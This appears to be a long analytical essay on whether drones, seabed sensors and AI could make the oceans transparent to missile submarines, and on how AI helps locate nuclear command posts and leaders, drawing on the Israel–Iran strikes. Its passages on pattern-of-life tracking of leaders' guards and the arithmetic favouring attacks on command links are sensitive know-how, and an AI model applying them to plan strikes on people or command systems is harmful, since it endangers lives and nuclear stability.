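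Barriers need far fewer sensors. The waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain are roughly 1,000 kilometres across, so a single line of sensors with a 2-kilometre range would take about 250. A real barrier would need several lines, since a submarine might pass undetected midway between two sensors during a storm. Cables to the shore can supply power and carry data, which removes two of drones' worst problems. But a barrier records only that a submarine went by. Unless something follows the submarine from there, the navy has to search the ocean again a week later.

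Barriers also work only against submarines that have to cross them. China is especially exposed because its submarines can reach the deep Pacific only through a few passages. Martinson describes Chinese naval authors who worry that American seabed sensors, surveillance ships and aircraft could cut their submarines off from important sea lanes. In response, Chinese military writers have proposed using underwater drones to find and damage American arrays.

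Trailing a submarine avoids having to search the ocean for it, because satellites can usually detect it in port or on the surface. In *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, Baker (2024) argues that drones are already changing how well states can detect and shadow vessels, including missile submarines, and that American policymakers must prepare for a day when their own fleet is vulnerable. Stationing a drone outside every base would certainly be cheaper than stationing an attack submarine there.

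The hard part of following a submarine with a drone is keeping up. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, lists speeds of 15 km/h for Orca, the largest American underwater drone, and 13 km/h for Australia's Ghost Shark. Missile submarines can exceed 37 km/h (20 knots). At that speed a submarine would outrun Orca and leave its 2-kilometre detection range in under six minutes. Sprinting makes a submarine much louder, so its captain would not want to sprint near other sonars, but a short sprint followed by a quiet turn might be enough to lose the drone.

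China claims that a drone about 40 metres long can travel at 37 km/h and has a range of 18,500 kilometres. If it could sustain that speed over its full range, it would run out of energy after about three weeks, while missile submarine patrols often last two months or more. Uncrewed surface ships carry more fuel and can use radio freely. The American research agency DARPA designed one, Sea Hunter, to follow diesel-electric submarines. But surface ships are easy to see, and the submarine's owner can block, jam or seize them. Underwater drones can be seized too. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they captured two American ones in the Strait of Hormuz in September 2026, according to *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026).

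Drones that enter a bastion have a smaller area to search, but they must search it under attack. In an illustrative bastion of 200,000 square kilometres, the 100 drones would have a 38 per cent chance of detecting a given submarine in a day. The defender can use mines, aircraft, attack submarines and its own seabed sensors against them, and every drone that surfaces to report may reveal its position.

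Stefanick's main argument is that new technology will help the defender more than the attacker, since sensors are easier to install, maintain and use close to home than off a distant enemy's coast. The United States also has fewer attack submarines, down from 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, when its strategy called for hunting Soviet missile submarines in their bastions, to 50 in 2022. Drones could make up for some of that loss, but Stefanick's case still seems strong because a defender can connect a sensor by cable and replace it when it breaks, while an attacker would have to get past the defences to do either.

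### Britain's Atlantic Net

In November 2026 the UK government announced a £90 million framework agreement with Ocean Infinity Solutions, a British marine robotics company, in the Ministry of Defence's *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables* (2026). The money pays for Atlantic Net, a network of sensors and uncrewed vehicles meant to give warships and attack submarines earlier warning of Russian submarines. Atlantic Net is the first phase of Atlantic Bastion, the Royal Navy's plan for a mixed force of crewed and uncrewed vessels in the North Atlantic. Atlantic Bastion is a surveillance and defence programme. Despite its name, it would not confine British missile submarines to a protected sea area.

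The navy is buying surveillance as a service. According to the Ministry of Defence's tender notice, *ATLANTIC NET* (2025), the contractor will own and operate the equipment under naval oversight and send its data directly to the naval commander ashore. In March 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the navy had narrowed the competing consortia from 26 to five and spent £5.6 million on developing and testing their proposals (Parallel Parliament, *Unmanned Marine Systems*, 2026).

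Forces News' *Atlantic Net* (2026) describes the network as a tripwire in the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The navy expects a minimum version to be ready in September 2027 and plans to cover three times the initial area by February 2028. Schuler (2026) reports in *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables* that Pollard also gave 2027 as the starting date. Ocean Infinity's part is to combine the vehicles, sensors, communications and data analysis into one system.

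Other parts of Atlantic Bastion are further off. The defence publisher Janes reports plans for a very large underwater drone, the Type 93, which would carry sensors, drop others on the seabed and possibly carry weapons. Sonar predictions need fresh measurements of the water. The Royal Navy's *Boost to ocean data collection thanks to new contract* (2026) announces a purchase of underwater gliders and floats from Teledyne to take these measurements, partly to support Atlantic Bastion.

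Atlantic Net's £90 million is roughly a tenth of the price of one of the navy's new anti-submarine frigates, so the project will not cover a whole ocean. It also may not detect many Russian missile submarines, because their missiles can reach their targets from bastions near home. Russian attack submarines and spy submarines have reasons to come through the gap, and some of them threaten British missile submarines. The project's stated purposes include protecting those British submarines and guarding cables, but sensors bought to guard cables can also detect missile submarines. No public document gives Atlantic Net's detection range or false alarm rate.

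### American drones and Chinese seabed networks

The United States has been slow to develop large underwater drones. O'Connor reports that Boeing's Orca is about five years late, according to a July 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. DARPA's Manta Ray may take another decade to enter service. In March 2026 Anduril said the Pentagon had chosen it to build another very large drone. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution told O'Connor that the United States "has no major operational program" for large underwater drones, partly because crossing the Atlantic or Pacific requires so much energy and onboard space.

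American companies have made more progress in combining sensors. According to Strachan, during the US Navy's 2026 exercise Lanternfish, Ultra Maritime used a seabed listening device to detect underwater drones and an active sonobuoy to locate them. Because the targets were drones, the test gives little indication of how far away the same equipment could detect a missile submarine.

China has been working on seabed surveillance since at least 2015, when a state shipbuilding company unveiled what became known as the "Underwater Great Wall". Clark (2025) says it consists of seabed microphones, drones, buoys and fibre-optic links, meant to watch important passages in the South China Sea and send data to naval command centres. Kirchberger (2023) lists fixed arrays at narrow passages among the tools of anti-submarine warfare and describes regional surveillance networks then still in development.

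The larger plan is called "Transparent Ocean". Horowitz describes five layers: cabled seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI software, called the "Deep Blue Brain" by Chinese military writers, that would combine the data. Asia Times adds that the seabed network would include docking stations where drones could recharge without surfacing. These stations would solve much of the energy and communication problem, at least near the cables.

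Horowitz thinks China's investment threatens American undersea superiority over time, but says the system is still in research, development and prototyping. Horowitz also thinks an AI-enabled transparent ocean is unlikely because communicating under water is so difficult. Jones says China's drones might be operational or might be "a form of misdirection".

Distance from the coast matters more than the number of detection layers. Erickson (2026), in a statement to the same commission, says China is developing layered detection inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines, but that its abilities beyond the chain "remain significantly more limited". American attack submarines would have to operate inside the chain in a war over Taiwan, where the network could detect them. American missile submarines can hit their targets from far outside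 it. The network may therefore affect nuclear forces mainly by protecting China's own missile submarines from American attack submarines.

### The simulation with a 5 per cent chance of escape

In August 2025, Meng Hao and colleagues at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute published a study in the Chinese journal *Electronics Optics & Control*. Chen reported it in the South China Morning Post under the headline "AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%", and the 5% figure spread quickly.

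DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) describes a study of an AI system that helps commanders hunt submarines. The system combines data from radar, underwater sensors and helicopter-dropped sonobuoys with measurements of temperature and salinity to build a picture of what is under the water, then recommends where to search next. In computer simulations, it located the submarine about 95 per cent of the time, even when the submarine zigzagged or released decoys. The researchers want language models to turn the results into simple advice for crews, and hope to add drone swarms and underwater robots later.

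The 5 per cent chance of escape is the share of simulations in which the system did not locate the submarine. heise's *Only 5 percent chance of escape* says that once the system has located a submarine, surface ships can target it. The 5 per cent figure therefore assumes that every located submarine is destroyed. If the weapons worked only 80 per cent of the time, the submarine's chance of survival would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 24 per cent. Neither DW nor heise reports how large the simulated search area was or how much noise the submarine made, and either could change the result completely.

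Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, a British defence think tank, reply in *Chinese Submarine Warfare* that the simulation assumes several layers of linked passive and active sensors. The method would presumably also need a lot of data on the target submarines' *signatures*, the sounds and other traces by which a sensor can recognise them. China would first have to put a lot of hardware in the water, so Black and Kaushal expect the method to work mainly in narrow passages and in seas that the Chinese navy already controls. They think the study supports the idea of layered, AI-assisted defence but does not prove that the sensors and underwater communications exist. They add that Atlantic Bastion relies on a similar principle.

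They do take the threat to American attack submarines near China seriously, and rightly. Their objection about signature data is harder to judge because nobody has published how many recordings of American submarines China has. Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful, but that expecting a fully networked system seems optimistic for now.

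Another Chinese simulation produced a much lower number. *Probabilistic perception-based TS-DQN decision-making for autonomous USV submarine search* trained an AI to steer a single uncrewed surface vessel in search of a submarine, rewarding it for reaching positions where its sonar was more likely to detect the target. The AI succeeded 38.85 per cent of the time, far more often than the other algorithms in the test. The two results don't contradict each other, because searching with one vessel and one sonar is a different problem from searching with a whole network. Both results also depend on what the programmers put into the simulated sea.

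Like the crews at RIMPAC, the Chinese helicopters would need a starting point. Suppose the 95 per cent figure is right for a hunt that starts in the correct place, but the only warning comes from the 100 drones in the million-square-kilometre example. The chance of locating the submarine that day is then 0.09 × 0.95, which is still about 9 per cent.

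## Are the oceans becoming transparent?

Submarines are finding it harder to hide in some waters, mainly narrow passages and seas near coasts lined with sensors. The quietest missile submarines can still hide in the open ocean, and probably still will be able to in 2040. Forecasts differ widely, partly because people mean different things by "transparent". The important question for deterrence is whether an attacker can locate submerged submarines reliably enough to attack them at will.

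### An 80 per cent chance by the 2050s

The most detailed forecast of transparency came out of a workshop at the Australian National University in May 2019. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, put the chance that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s at 80 per cent. They got this number in four steps:

1. They listed ten issues that bear on the question, such as batteries, underwater communication, new sensors and ways for submarines to avoid detection. Each had two possible outcomes, which started at 50 per cent.
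2. They judged how strongly each issue influences the others. For example, if underwater communication improves enough, drones are 75 per cent likely to become good enough for a dense sensor network. Fast-moving fields like computing got 90 per cent.
3. They added evidence from 16 publications, weighted for reliability, and turned it into opinions about the outcomes.
4. A program called Intelfuze combined everything using subjective logic, a kind of probability calculation that also records how sure people are of each number.

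In further runs of the model, with some issues neutralised, the chance fell to 71 per cent for a hunter without favourable geography and rose to 88 per cent if submarines got no better at avoiding detection.

In the model, each technology raises the probability, but an ocean-wide network would need most of them to work at once. Suppose it needs drones, power, communication, sensors and a way to combine them. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being good enough, the chance of all five being good enough is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. At 75 per cent each, it is 24 per cent.

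The model also rests on less evidence than it appears to. A single think-tank report from 2015 supplied opinions on eight of the ten issues, so if that report was too optimistic, most of the model was too. A paper on finding sharks from DNA in seawater was counted as support for the view that new sensors will detect quiet submarines. Of the 29 opinions, 27 favoured detection. The model contains no detection ranges, noise levels or search areas.

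Bradbury and colleagues concluded that the task of staying hidden "may be insuperable", because progress in hiding lowered the chance of transparency only from 88 to 80 per cent. But this small effect largely reflects their own assumptions, since hiding was one of ten issues and they gave it less influence on the result than geography or the ability to combine sensors. They did warn against reading the numbers as precise and preferred the word "likely". They also had a good reason to work with broad fields of science, since nobody can say which particular inventions will exist in thirty years. Norman Friedman, a naval historian writing for the same university project a year earlier, expected missile submarines to become less vulnerable, because better knowledge of the sea also helps their crews choose where to hide.

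### Stupples on the 2030s

David Stupples, a professor of electronic and radio engineering at City St George's in London, expects change much sooner. In a 2025 article for The Conversation, he wrote that by the 2030s the oceans may become as transparent to sensors as radar made the skies. He argues, without calculating a probability, that many technologies are improving together and that AI can combine their weak signals into one confident detection.

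Quantum magnetometers are much less promising than some of the other technologies. Stupples says they could in theory detect a submarine's hull tens of kilometres away. But the hull's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so extending the range from 1 to 30 kilometres would take a sensor 27,000 times as sensitive.

Listening through internet cables is more plausible. An instrument on shore sends laser pulses down an optical fibre and measures the light that tiny flaws in the glass scatter back. Sound stretches the fibre slightly and changes that light, so the cable works like a long line of microphones. Because the returning light fades, a standard instrument reaches only about 100 kilometres from shore, which favours the country that owns the coast.

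Stupples also expects AI to predict where submarines will go by learning how they navigate. That would take records of many past patrols, which an opponent could collect only by tracking the submarines in the first place. Stupples says Sea Hunter, the American uncrewed ship, has followed a diesel-electric submarine for long periods. That does not show it could follow a missile submarine, which, unlike most diesel-electric submarines, doesn't regularly have to come near the surface to recharge its batteries.

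Stupples concedes that the vision is "technically ambitious" and that submarines will adapt, perhaps with decoy drones. The article makes a reasonable case that detection will improve, but gives little reason to expect the oceans to become transparent within a decade or so.

### What the physics rules out

In "Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'" (*International Security*, 2026), Sanchez examines the same technologies and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection. Sanchez calls that improvement evolutionary rather than revolutionary and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

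The method is to estimate each sensor's performance to the nearest factor of ten and compare it with what a search would need. In an earlier seminar abstract, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez concluded that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors fall short because they don't address what currently limits detection, and that satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future.

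Rough estimates are good enough for sensors that fall far short. If a laser has to be thousands of times more powerful, an error of a factor of three hardly matters. The estimates are less conclusive about AI because they depend on what algorithms have achieved in the unclassified literature. Navies have better recordings than academics do, and AI improves every few months, so this is the part of Sanchez's conclusion most likely to go out of date. Even with more computing power, an algorithm would still have to find a submarine whose sound is often far weaker than the noise around it.

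In *AI below the waterline* (2026), written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Bruce Jones and David Victor similarly conclude that physics, "for now", keeps the seas far from transparent, though they accept that the AI revolution is real. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), they focus on communication. AI can connect many sensors and weapons in a "kill web" on land and in the air, but water limits such connections, so they expect stealth to matter more than connectivity.

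### Do the gains add up or multiply?

Stupples's case depends on many weak signals adding up to a strong one. Stefanick describes two ways to combine them. In the simpler one, each sensor processes its own data and sends a short report with a time and position when it detects something. In the other, the sensors send their raw data to a computer, which searches all of it for a submarine's track. The second method can find fainter targets, because a sound too weak to trigger any single sensor may still form a pattern across several.

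Raw sound from an underwater drone contains far more data than a short contact report. For example, a drone with 100 microphones, each sampled 10,000 times a second at 16 bits, would produce 16 million bits a second. An acoustic modem might send 10,000 bits a second over a few kilometres, so an hour of raw sound would take 1,600 hours, or about 67 days, to send, while a contact report would take a fraction of a second. AI on board can help by sending a compact summary of faint signals instead of a simple yes or no, though some information is lost. Seabed sensors with a cable to shore avoid the problem.

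Different kinds of sensors also have to be near the submarine at the same time. If a sonar can detect it from 10 kilometres and a magnetometer from 1, the magnetometer covers only a hundredth of the sonar's area. It can help confirm a sonar contact but adds almost nothing to the search.

Improvements in detection range and in the number of drones, however, do multiply. A navy with twice the detection range and ten times as many drones can sweep twenty times as much sea in a day. The table applies this to the earlier example of 100 drones moving at 10 km/h and assumes that nobody interferes with them.

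| Waters and detection range (illustrative) | Chance per day, 100 drones | Chance per day, 1,000 drones with twice the range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million km², 0.18 km | 0.04% | 0.9% |
| 20 million km², 2 km | 0.5% | 9% |
| 1 million km², 2 km | 9% | 85% |
| 200,000 km², 2 km | 38% | nearly 100% |

The same improvement makes the smallest sea almost transparent but leaves the largest mostly opaque, so Stupples could be right about a coastal sea while Sanchez is right about the Pacific. In practice, though, the smallest sea might well be a bastion, where the defender would destroy many of the drones.

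### From one detection to a track

Bradbury and colleagues call an ocean transparent if sensors are fine-grained enough to detect large objects like submarines. This is a much lower standard than being able to attack them at will. If a network detects a submarine every four hours and the submarine moves at 10 km/h, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres by the next detection. Their 80 per cent figure is therefore not a forecast that missile submarines will lose their protection.

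Software has to join separate detections into a track, and false alarms make this much harder. It may link a whale, a fishing boat and a real contact into a plausible path that no submarine took. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that once false alarms become dense enough, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power. Better AI can raise that threshold by rejecting more false alarms, but it can't do much if the sensors rarely detect the real submarine.

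A drone could avoid this problem by staying close behind the submarine, but a single passive sonar gives only the direction of a sound. To work out the distance, the drone has to manoeuvre and listen from several positions. Over a long chase, it also needs to be faster than the submarine while staying quiet. Several drones could compare directions instead, but they would have to communicate, which might reveal them. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that drones would also have to relieve each other as their energy ran out, and that gliders that can stay at sea for very long periods are too slow to follow a submarine. They thought claims of a transparent ocean probably overstated what cheap drones could do.

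### Whose submarines, and how many

American missile submarines are probably the quietest nuclear-powered submarines in the world, and their Columbia-class replacements should be even harder to detect. According to Stefanick, they patrol largely without escorts because it is impractical to search so much ocean for them. Russia and China instead rely on bastions, which are defended waters close to home.

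Russia's newest submarines may be catching up with American ones in quietness. US naval intelligence judged Borei-class missile submarines only slightly noisier than Severodvinsk-class attack submarines, and in 2021 an American general told Congress that the Severodvinsk class was nearly as quiet as American submarines.

The evidence on how easily China's missile submarines can be detected is contradictory. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated the Jin class as easier to detect than Russia's Cold War-era Akula class. A Chinese source had claimed the Jin class was about as quiet as the American Los Angeles class. Both assessments are old, and China has since modified the design. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, testified in 2018 that the navy could not count on finding Chinese missile submarines when a crisis began. Analysts quoted by Stefanick said in 2023 that China was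 close to building world-class nuclear submarines.

If China made its submarines 10 decibels quieter, the range at which sonar could detect them would fall by about two-thirds, assuming spherical spreading. That would more than cancel a 5-decibel gain from AI. American designers have less room for this, because further quieting brings little benefit once a submarine is quiet enough compared with the sea. Bradbury and colleagues are right that navies will not be able to repeat the huge noise reductions of the Cold War, but a submarine that is already quiet compared with the sea doesn't need another reduction of that size to stay hidden.

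The survival of a deterrent also depends on how many submarines are at sea. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. Britain normally has one on patrol, so the chance of losing its whole patrolling force is also 50 per cent. If the United States had eight at sea, an illustrative number, the chance of losing all of them would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 per cent, as long as the chances are independent. A shared flaw, such as a noisy pump fitted to every boat, would make the larger fleet less safe than this suggests. Even so, a detection method that barely affected American deterrence could severely weaken Britain's.

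Sanchez's reassurance also applies only to some fleets. Harvard's Belfer Center summarizes the article in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, which limits the finding to "currently survivable" forces. The finding does not cover noisy submarines that an opponent can already follow.

### What navies say about their own boats

Vice Admiral Richard Seif, who commands the US Navy's submarine forces, told Congress's US-China commission in March 2026 that China's seabed sensors and drones would probably not make the sea transparent but would shrink the "stealth margin", particularly near narrow passages (Seif 2026, *Preserving America's Undersea Advantage in the Indo-Pacific*). He called missile submarines the most survivable part of the American deterrent, and added that a country can gain an advantage without making the whole ocean transparent.

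The navy has an interest in both parts of this message. Deterrence works better if opponents believe that the submarines are safe, so an admiral with doubts would be unlikely to air them in public. A growing Chinese threat supports Seif's request for more submarines, drones and shipyard capacity. Rear Admiral Charles Richard gave the same reassurance in 2016, when he called the transparent ocean a "mirage". But Erickson, who told the same commission that American undersea advantages are eroding, also thinks the United States keeps major advantages in stealth and experience.

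Spending may be better evidence than testimony. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France are all building or designing new missile submarines, which they would be less likely to do if their own secret research showed that the boats would soon be easy to find. This evidence is not conclusive, because shipbuilding programmes are hard to stop and Britain has no other nuclear weapons.

Peck (2026) reports in *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones* that the US Navy is also looking for better ways to protect its missile submarines and their shore installations. Boats in port or on the surface are much easier targets than submerged ones. In December 2025 Ukraine attacked a Russian Kilo-class submarine with an underwater drone, but the submarine was moored at Novorossiysk, so the drone did not have to find it at sea. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute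 told O'Connor that the United States should learn from the attack, and she expects growing drone fleets to make the seabed "more transparent over time".

Ruitenberg (2026), in *UK's Royal Navy has 'serious' anti-submarine warfare gap, committee finds*, reports that the gap weakens Britain's ability to respond to Russian submarines and underwater sabotage. Britain has this gap despite having some of the best geography in the world for detecting submarines, which suggests that better sensors do not help much if a navy lacks the forces to use them.

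### How far ahead to look

The forecasts cover different periods. Stupples writes about the 2030s, and Bradbury and colleagues about the 2050s. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for 20 years and beyond. According to a Hoover Institution analysis, new sensors and drones might revolutionise submarine operations in the late 2030s and 2040s but all face substantial development problems.

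In *The Sea Got Darker*, an article for the Indian defence magazine Force, Commander Shrikumar doubts that the oceans will become transparent soon but notes that the new submarines will serve into the 2080s. He quotes the scholar Daniel Moran, who points out that radio telescopes became 10,000 times as sensitive in fifty years. The same gain in sonar, 40 decibels, would raise the detection range against a modern American submarine from 0.18 to 18 kilometres, assuming spherical spreading. But astronomers achieved much of their gain by reducing noise inside their receivers, whereas most of the noise that limits a good sonar comes from the sea.

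The date depends heavily on how fast search capacity grows. Raising the 100 drones' daily chance of finding a submarine in 20 million square kilometres from 0.5 to 90 per cent means sweeping 480 times as much water, which takes about nine doublings of capacity. A navy would reach 90 per cent around 2053 if its capacity doubled every three years, and around 2080 if it doubled every six. Reaching the same chance against a modern American submarine, which can be detected only within 0.18 kilometres, would take three or four more doublings.

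Nobody knows how fast search capacity will grow, and AI could quicken that growth by speeding up sensor research. These numbers are compatible with both Sanchez's doubts about the coming decades and a large increase in detection by the 2050s. They are much harder to reconcile with Stupples's date, because search capacity would have to double every year from now on for the open ocean to become transparent even to detection by 2035.

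## Can AI help locate nuclear command posts, communications and leaders?

AI can help an attacker find leaders and mobile command posts. It adds little against large transmitters, satellites and main headquarters, whose locations are already public. An attacker that can't find every submarine and launcher has a strong reason to target the command system instead, since it might be able to stop the order to fire from reaching those weapons.

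Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sites and links through which leaders receive warning and order the use of nuclear weapons. The American system grew piece by piece over decades and has over 250 components, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026).

### What gives each part away

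| Part | Is its location secret? | What sensors can pick up | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Offices no, movements often | Guards' phones, motorcades, street cameras | A lot |
| Fixed command posts | Main ones no, some fallback sites yes | Digging, power supply, antennas, staff cars | Spotting the secret ones |
| Mobile posts on land | Yes, once they disperse | Vehicles, radio signals | About as much as for missile launchers |
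| Airborne posts and relays | Bases no, positions in flight sometimes | Radar echoes, radio signals, public flight data | Matching scattered sightings |
| Satellites | No | Predictable orbits, radio signals | Very little |
| Very-low-frequency transmitters | No | Huge antennas, powerful signals | Almost nothing |

Very-low-frequency (VLF) radio is one of the few ways to send an order to a submarine under water. At 20,000 cycles per second, the waves are 15 kilometres long and lose only about 5 decibels per metre of seawater, so a submarine can still receive them several metres down. Waves this long need antennas hundreds of metres high, which are too large to hide. But the submarine only receives, so finding the transmitter does not reveal the submarine's location.

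Satellites are just as exposed, and it matters how many of them an attacker has to destroy. The United States has six main satellites that watch for missile launches and plans to replace them with another six. Hays and Mineiro (2024) report in *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* that General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, has raised the idea of spreading nuclear command across 400 satellites.

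Deep bunkers can survive an attack even if the enemy knows where they are. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that some are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

The curve of the Earth hides aircraft from distant ground radars, which can detect an aircraft at an altitude of 10 kilometres from at most about 400 kilometres away. Half an hour after the radar loses it, an aircraft flying at 800 km/h could be anywhere in a circle of about 500,000 square kilometres, 400 times the area for a missile launcher driving at 40 km/h. Radar satellites would remove this protection, and the United States has already ordered some that detect moving aircraft. If they work and other countries build them too, airborne command posts could become easy to track before missile launchers do.

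Mobile command posts on land can hide in the same places as launchers, but they have to communicate more. A launcher crew can sit in a tunnel and wait for orders, which a command post has to send.

### How software learns a routine

Intelligence officers call the routine of a person or place its *pattern of life*. To build one, software first has to link related records, such as those of a phone, a car and a face that keep appearing at the same places and times. It can then flag departures from the routine, as it would for a missile garrison.

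Leaders may avoid phones and cameras, but the people around them usually don't. *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, describes how a hacked traffic camera in Tehran showed where senior officials' bodyguards parked their own cars. Algorithms added the guards' addresses, working hours and routes, and whom they usually protected. Israel also used social network analysis, which treats people as points and their contacts as lines between them. This can identify people who connect many groups and so may matter more than their rank suggests.

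The same approach could show that a whole command system is preparing for war. Suppose an agency watches 200 possible command sites, and its software wrongly flags each of them on 1 per cent of days. That produces an average of two false alarms a day, so a single alarm means little. If the software flags 20 sites on the same day, chance is not a plausible explanation, provided the errors are independent. They may not be, since a snowstorm, for example, could change the routine at every site at once.

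Working out what an anomaly means is harder than detecting it. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer about a fictional war, describes software that flags twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre, because unmarked trucks are using it. The trucks might belong to an army or a charity. Software that has learned a leader's habits is also much less useful in a crisis, when the leader may go somewhere for the first time in years.

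### The hunt for Iran's leaders

The best-documented cases come from Israel's wars with Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) describes a classified AI system that searches stolen data for clues to Iranian leaders' locations and behavior. The data came from informants, street cameras, payment systems and the hubs through which Iran routes its internet traffic. Iran had built these hubs so that it could cut its citizens off from the internet, but officials' guards, advisers and relatives also communicated through them.

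On 13 June 2025 Israel killed Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the force that operates Iran's missiles. A former Israeli officer said Israel adjusted the strike as Hajizadeh moved from an office to a nearby apartment. Other missiles changed course in flight to follow their targets. Such adjustments remove the delay between the last sighting of a target and the weapon's arrival, a delay that usually gives a mobile launcher time to escape.

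On 28 February 2026, Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with several of the country's top commanders. Israeli intelligence had been following the group's almost weekly meetings for much of the previous year. When the group moved that day's meeting from the evening to the morning, Israel found out in time and rescheduled the attack.

It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to this. The Irish Times reports that hacked cameras and phone networks showed the meeting was on schedule, but that the Americans had something "more concrete", a human source. Israeli doctrine also required two senior officers to confirm the target independently. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026), a senior Israeli defence official credited the hacked cameras with locating Khamenei, but NPR had not confirmed the Financial Times' account of how Israel combined the data.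 Nearly all of these sources are anonymous officials, who have reason to make their intelligence services look formidable.

The targeting also went wrong at times. In early March, Israel bombed a building in Qom where it expected dozens of clerics to gather to choose Khamenei's successor, but they were meeting online. An Israeli official said afterwards that the aim had been to stop the meeting, not to kill anyone. Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who succeeded him, survived the February strike partly because he had stepped into a garden.

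Israeli hackers broke into Iranian security databases that listed crisis headquarters and fallback sites for leaders. This may be the most worrying detail for nuclear command, because a secret bunker hidden from satellites can still appear in a maintenance contract or a list of duty officers. AI makes it much quicker to find such a mention among millions of stolen documents.

### Would this work against a major nuclear power?

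Israel's methods for finding Iranian leaders would be easier to use against Russia and China than its methods for killing them. Moscow and Beijing also have many cameras and phones, and Russian and Chinese leaders also depend on guards and drivers. When Iran restricted the phones of its leaders' guards in 2025, Israeli officials said this set them back only temporarily, because the guards checked their phones as soon as their shifts ended. A nuclear attacker could also use less precise information, since Israel had to know which building Khamenei was in, but an attacker with a large warhead may only need to know which part of the city a leader is in.

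But Israel struck a country whose air defences it had largely disabled, and after the first day its drones and fighters patrolled overhead constantly. Nobody could do that over Russia or China at the start of a nuclear war. Khamenei was also above ground, although he had two bunkers that Israeli bombs could not have reached. Weeks later, Israeli officials were still amazed that he and his commanders had met above ground with an American fleet nearby. They had expected the hunt to become much harder once the war began and the leaders went underground. A nuclear power that feared an attack would probably send its leaders underground, or into the air, before the first strike.

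An attacker would also have only minutes to stop everyone who could order retaliation, so killing one leader would not be enough.

### Attacking command instead of weapons

Most discussion of deterrence concerns warheads and the vehicles that deliver them, as Nautilus Institute's *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) points out, although a leader can't use any of them without a working command system. This gives attackers an apparent shortcut. Suppose five people or posts could order retaliation, and five separate links could carry the order. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of eliminating each one, its chance of eliminating all five authorities is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Its chance of cutting all five links is the same. Retaliation stops if either attempt succeeds, so the overall chance is

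1 − (1 − 0.59)² ≈ 83 per cent

Destroying 200 dispersed launchers is much harder. Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attacker would destroy all 200 only 13 per cent of the time.

These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that no weapon can fire without a new order. They still show why the idea is attractive, especially against a state that keeps tight control of its weapons. Chinese crews, for example, presumably need orders and time before they can fire, since most of their warheads are in storage.

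Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes how a counterforce strike might work in the mid-2030s. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes. Killing the leaders at the same time would force the survivors to pass launch authority to a backup, which Pimpale expects to take at least tens of minutes. Cyberattacks could delay warnings and orders further, and Pimpale thinks AI research would help most directly with these. Meanwhile, the attacker would destroy the silos, garrisons and ports.

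This plan works only against weapons the attacker can already find. A half-hour delay gives the attacker time to destroy a missile in a known silo, but a submarine in the open ocean can wait days for its orders. Pimpale calls disrupting the response "necessary rather than sufficient", because the attacker would still have to find the hidden weapons or intercept their missiles. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed alongside Lalwani, similarly said that a cyberattack might give the attacker time to track submarines and launchers.

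Many of the war games that American planners ran during the Cold War began with Soviet strikes on Washington and high-altitude explosions meant to knock out power and telephones. According to Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, the planners expected that the United States would still respond after such an attack, but that its response would be "ragged" and less devastating.

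The war with Iran is a recent conventional test of the idea. The United States used the Maven system to hit more than 2,000 command-and-control targets in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Israel's military counted more than 250 senior officials killed in the first month. Yet *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers almost nine months after the war began. The strikes may well have made Iran's attacks smaller and less coordinated, but that would not be enough against a nuclear power.

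### Spare links and orders given in advance

Nuclear states build several ways to send the same message. The American network uses copper and fibre-optic cables, radio waves that follow the ground or bounce off the upper atmosphere, and relays on aircraft and satellites, according to CSIS's *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*. It also uses frequencies from very low to extremely high, so no single kind of jamming or nuclear effect is likely to block them all.

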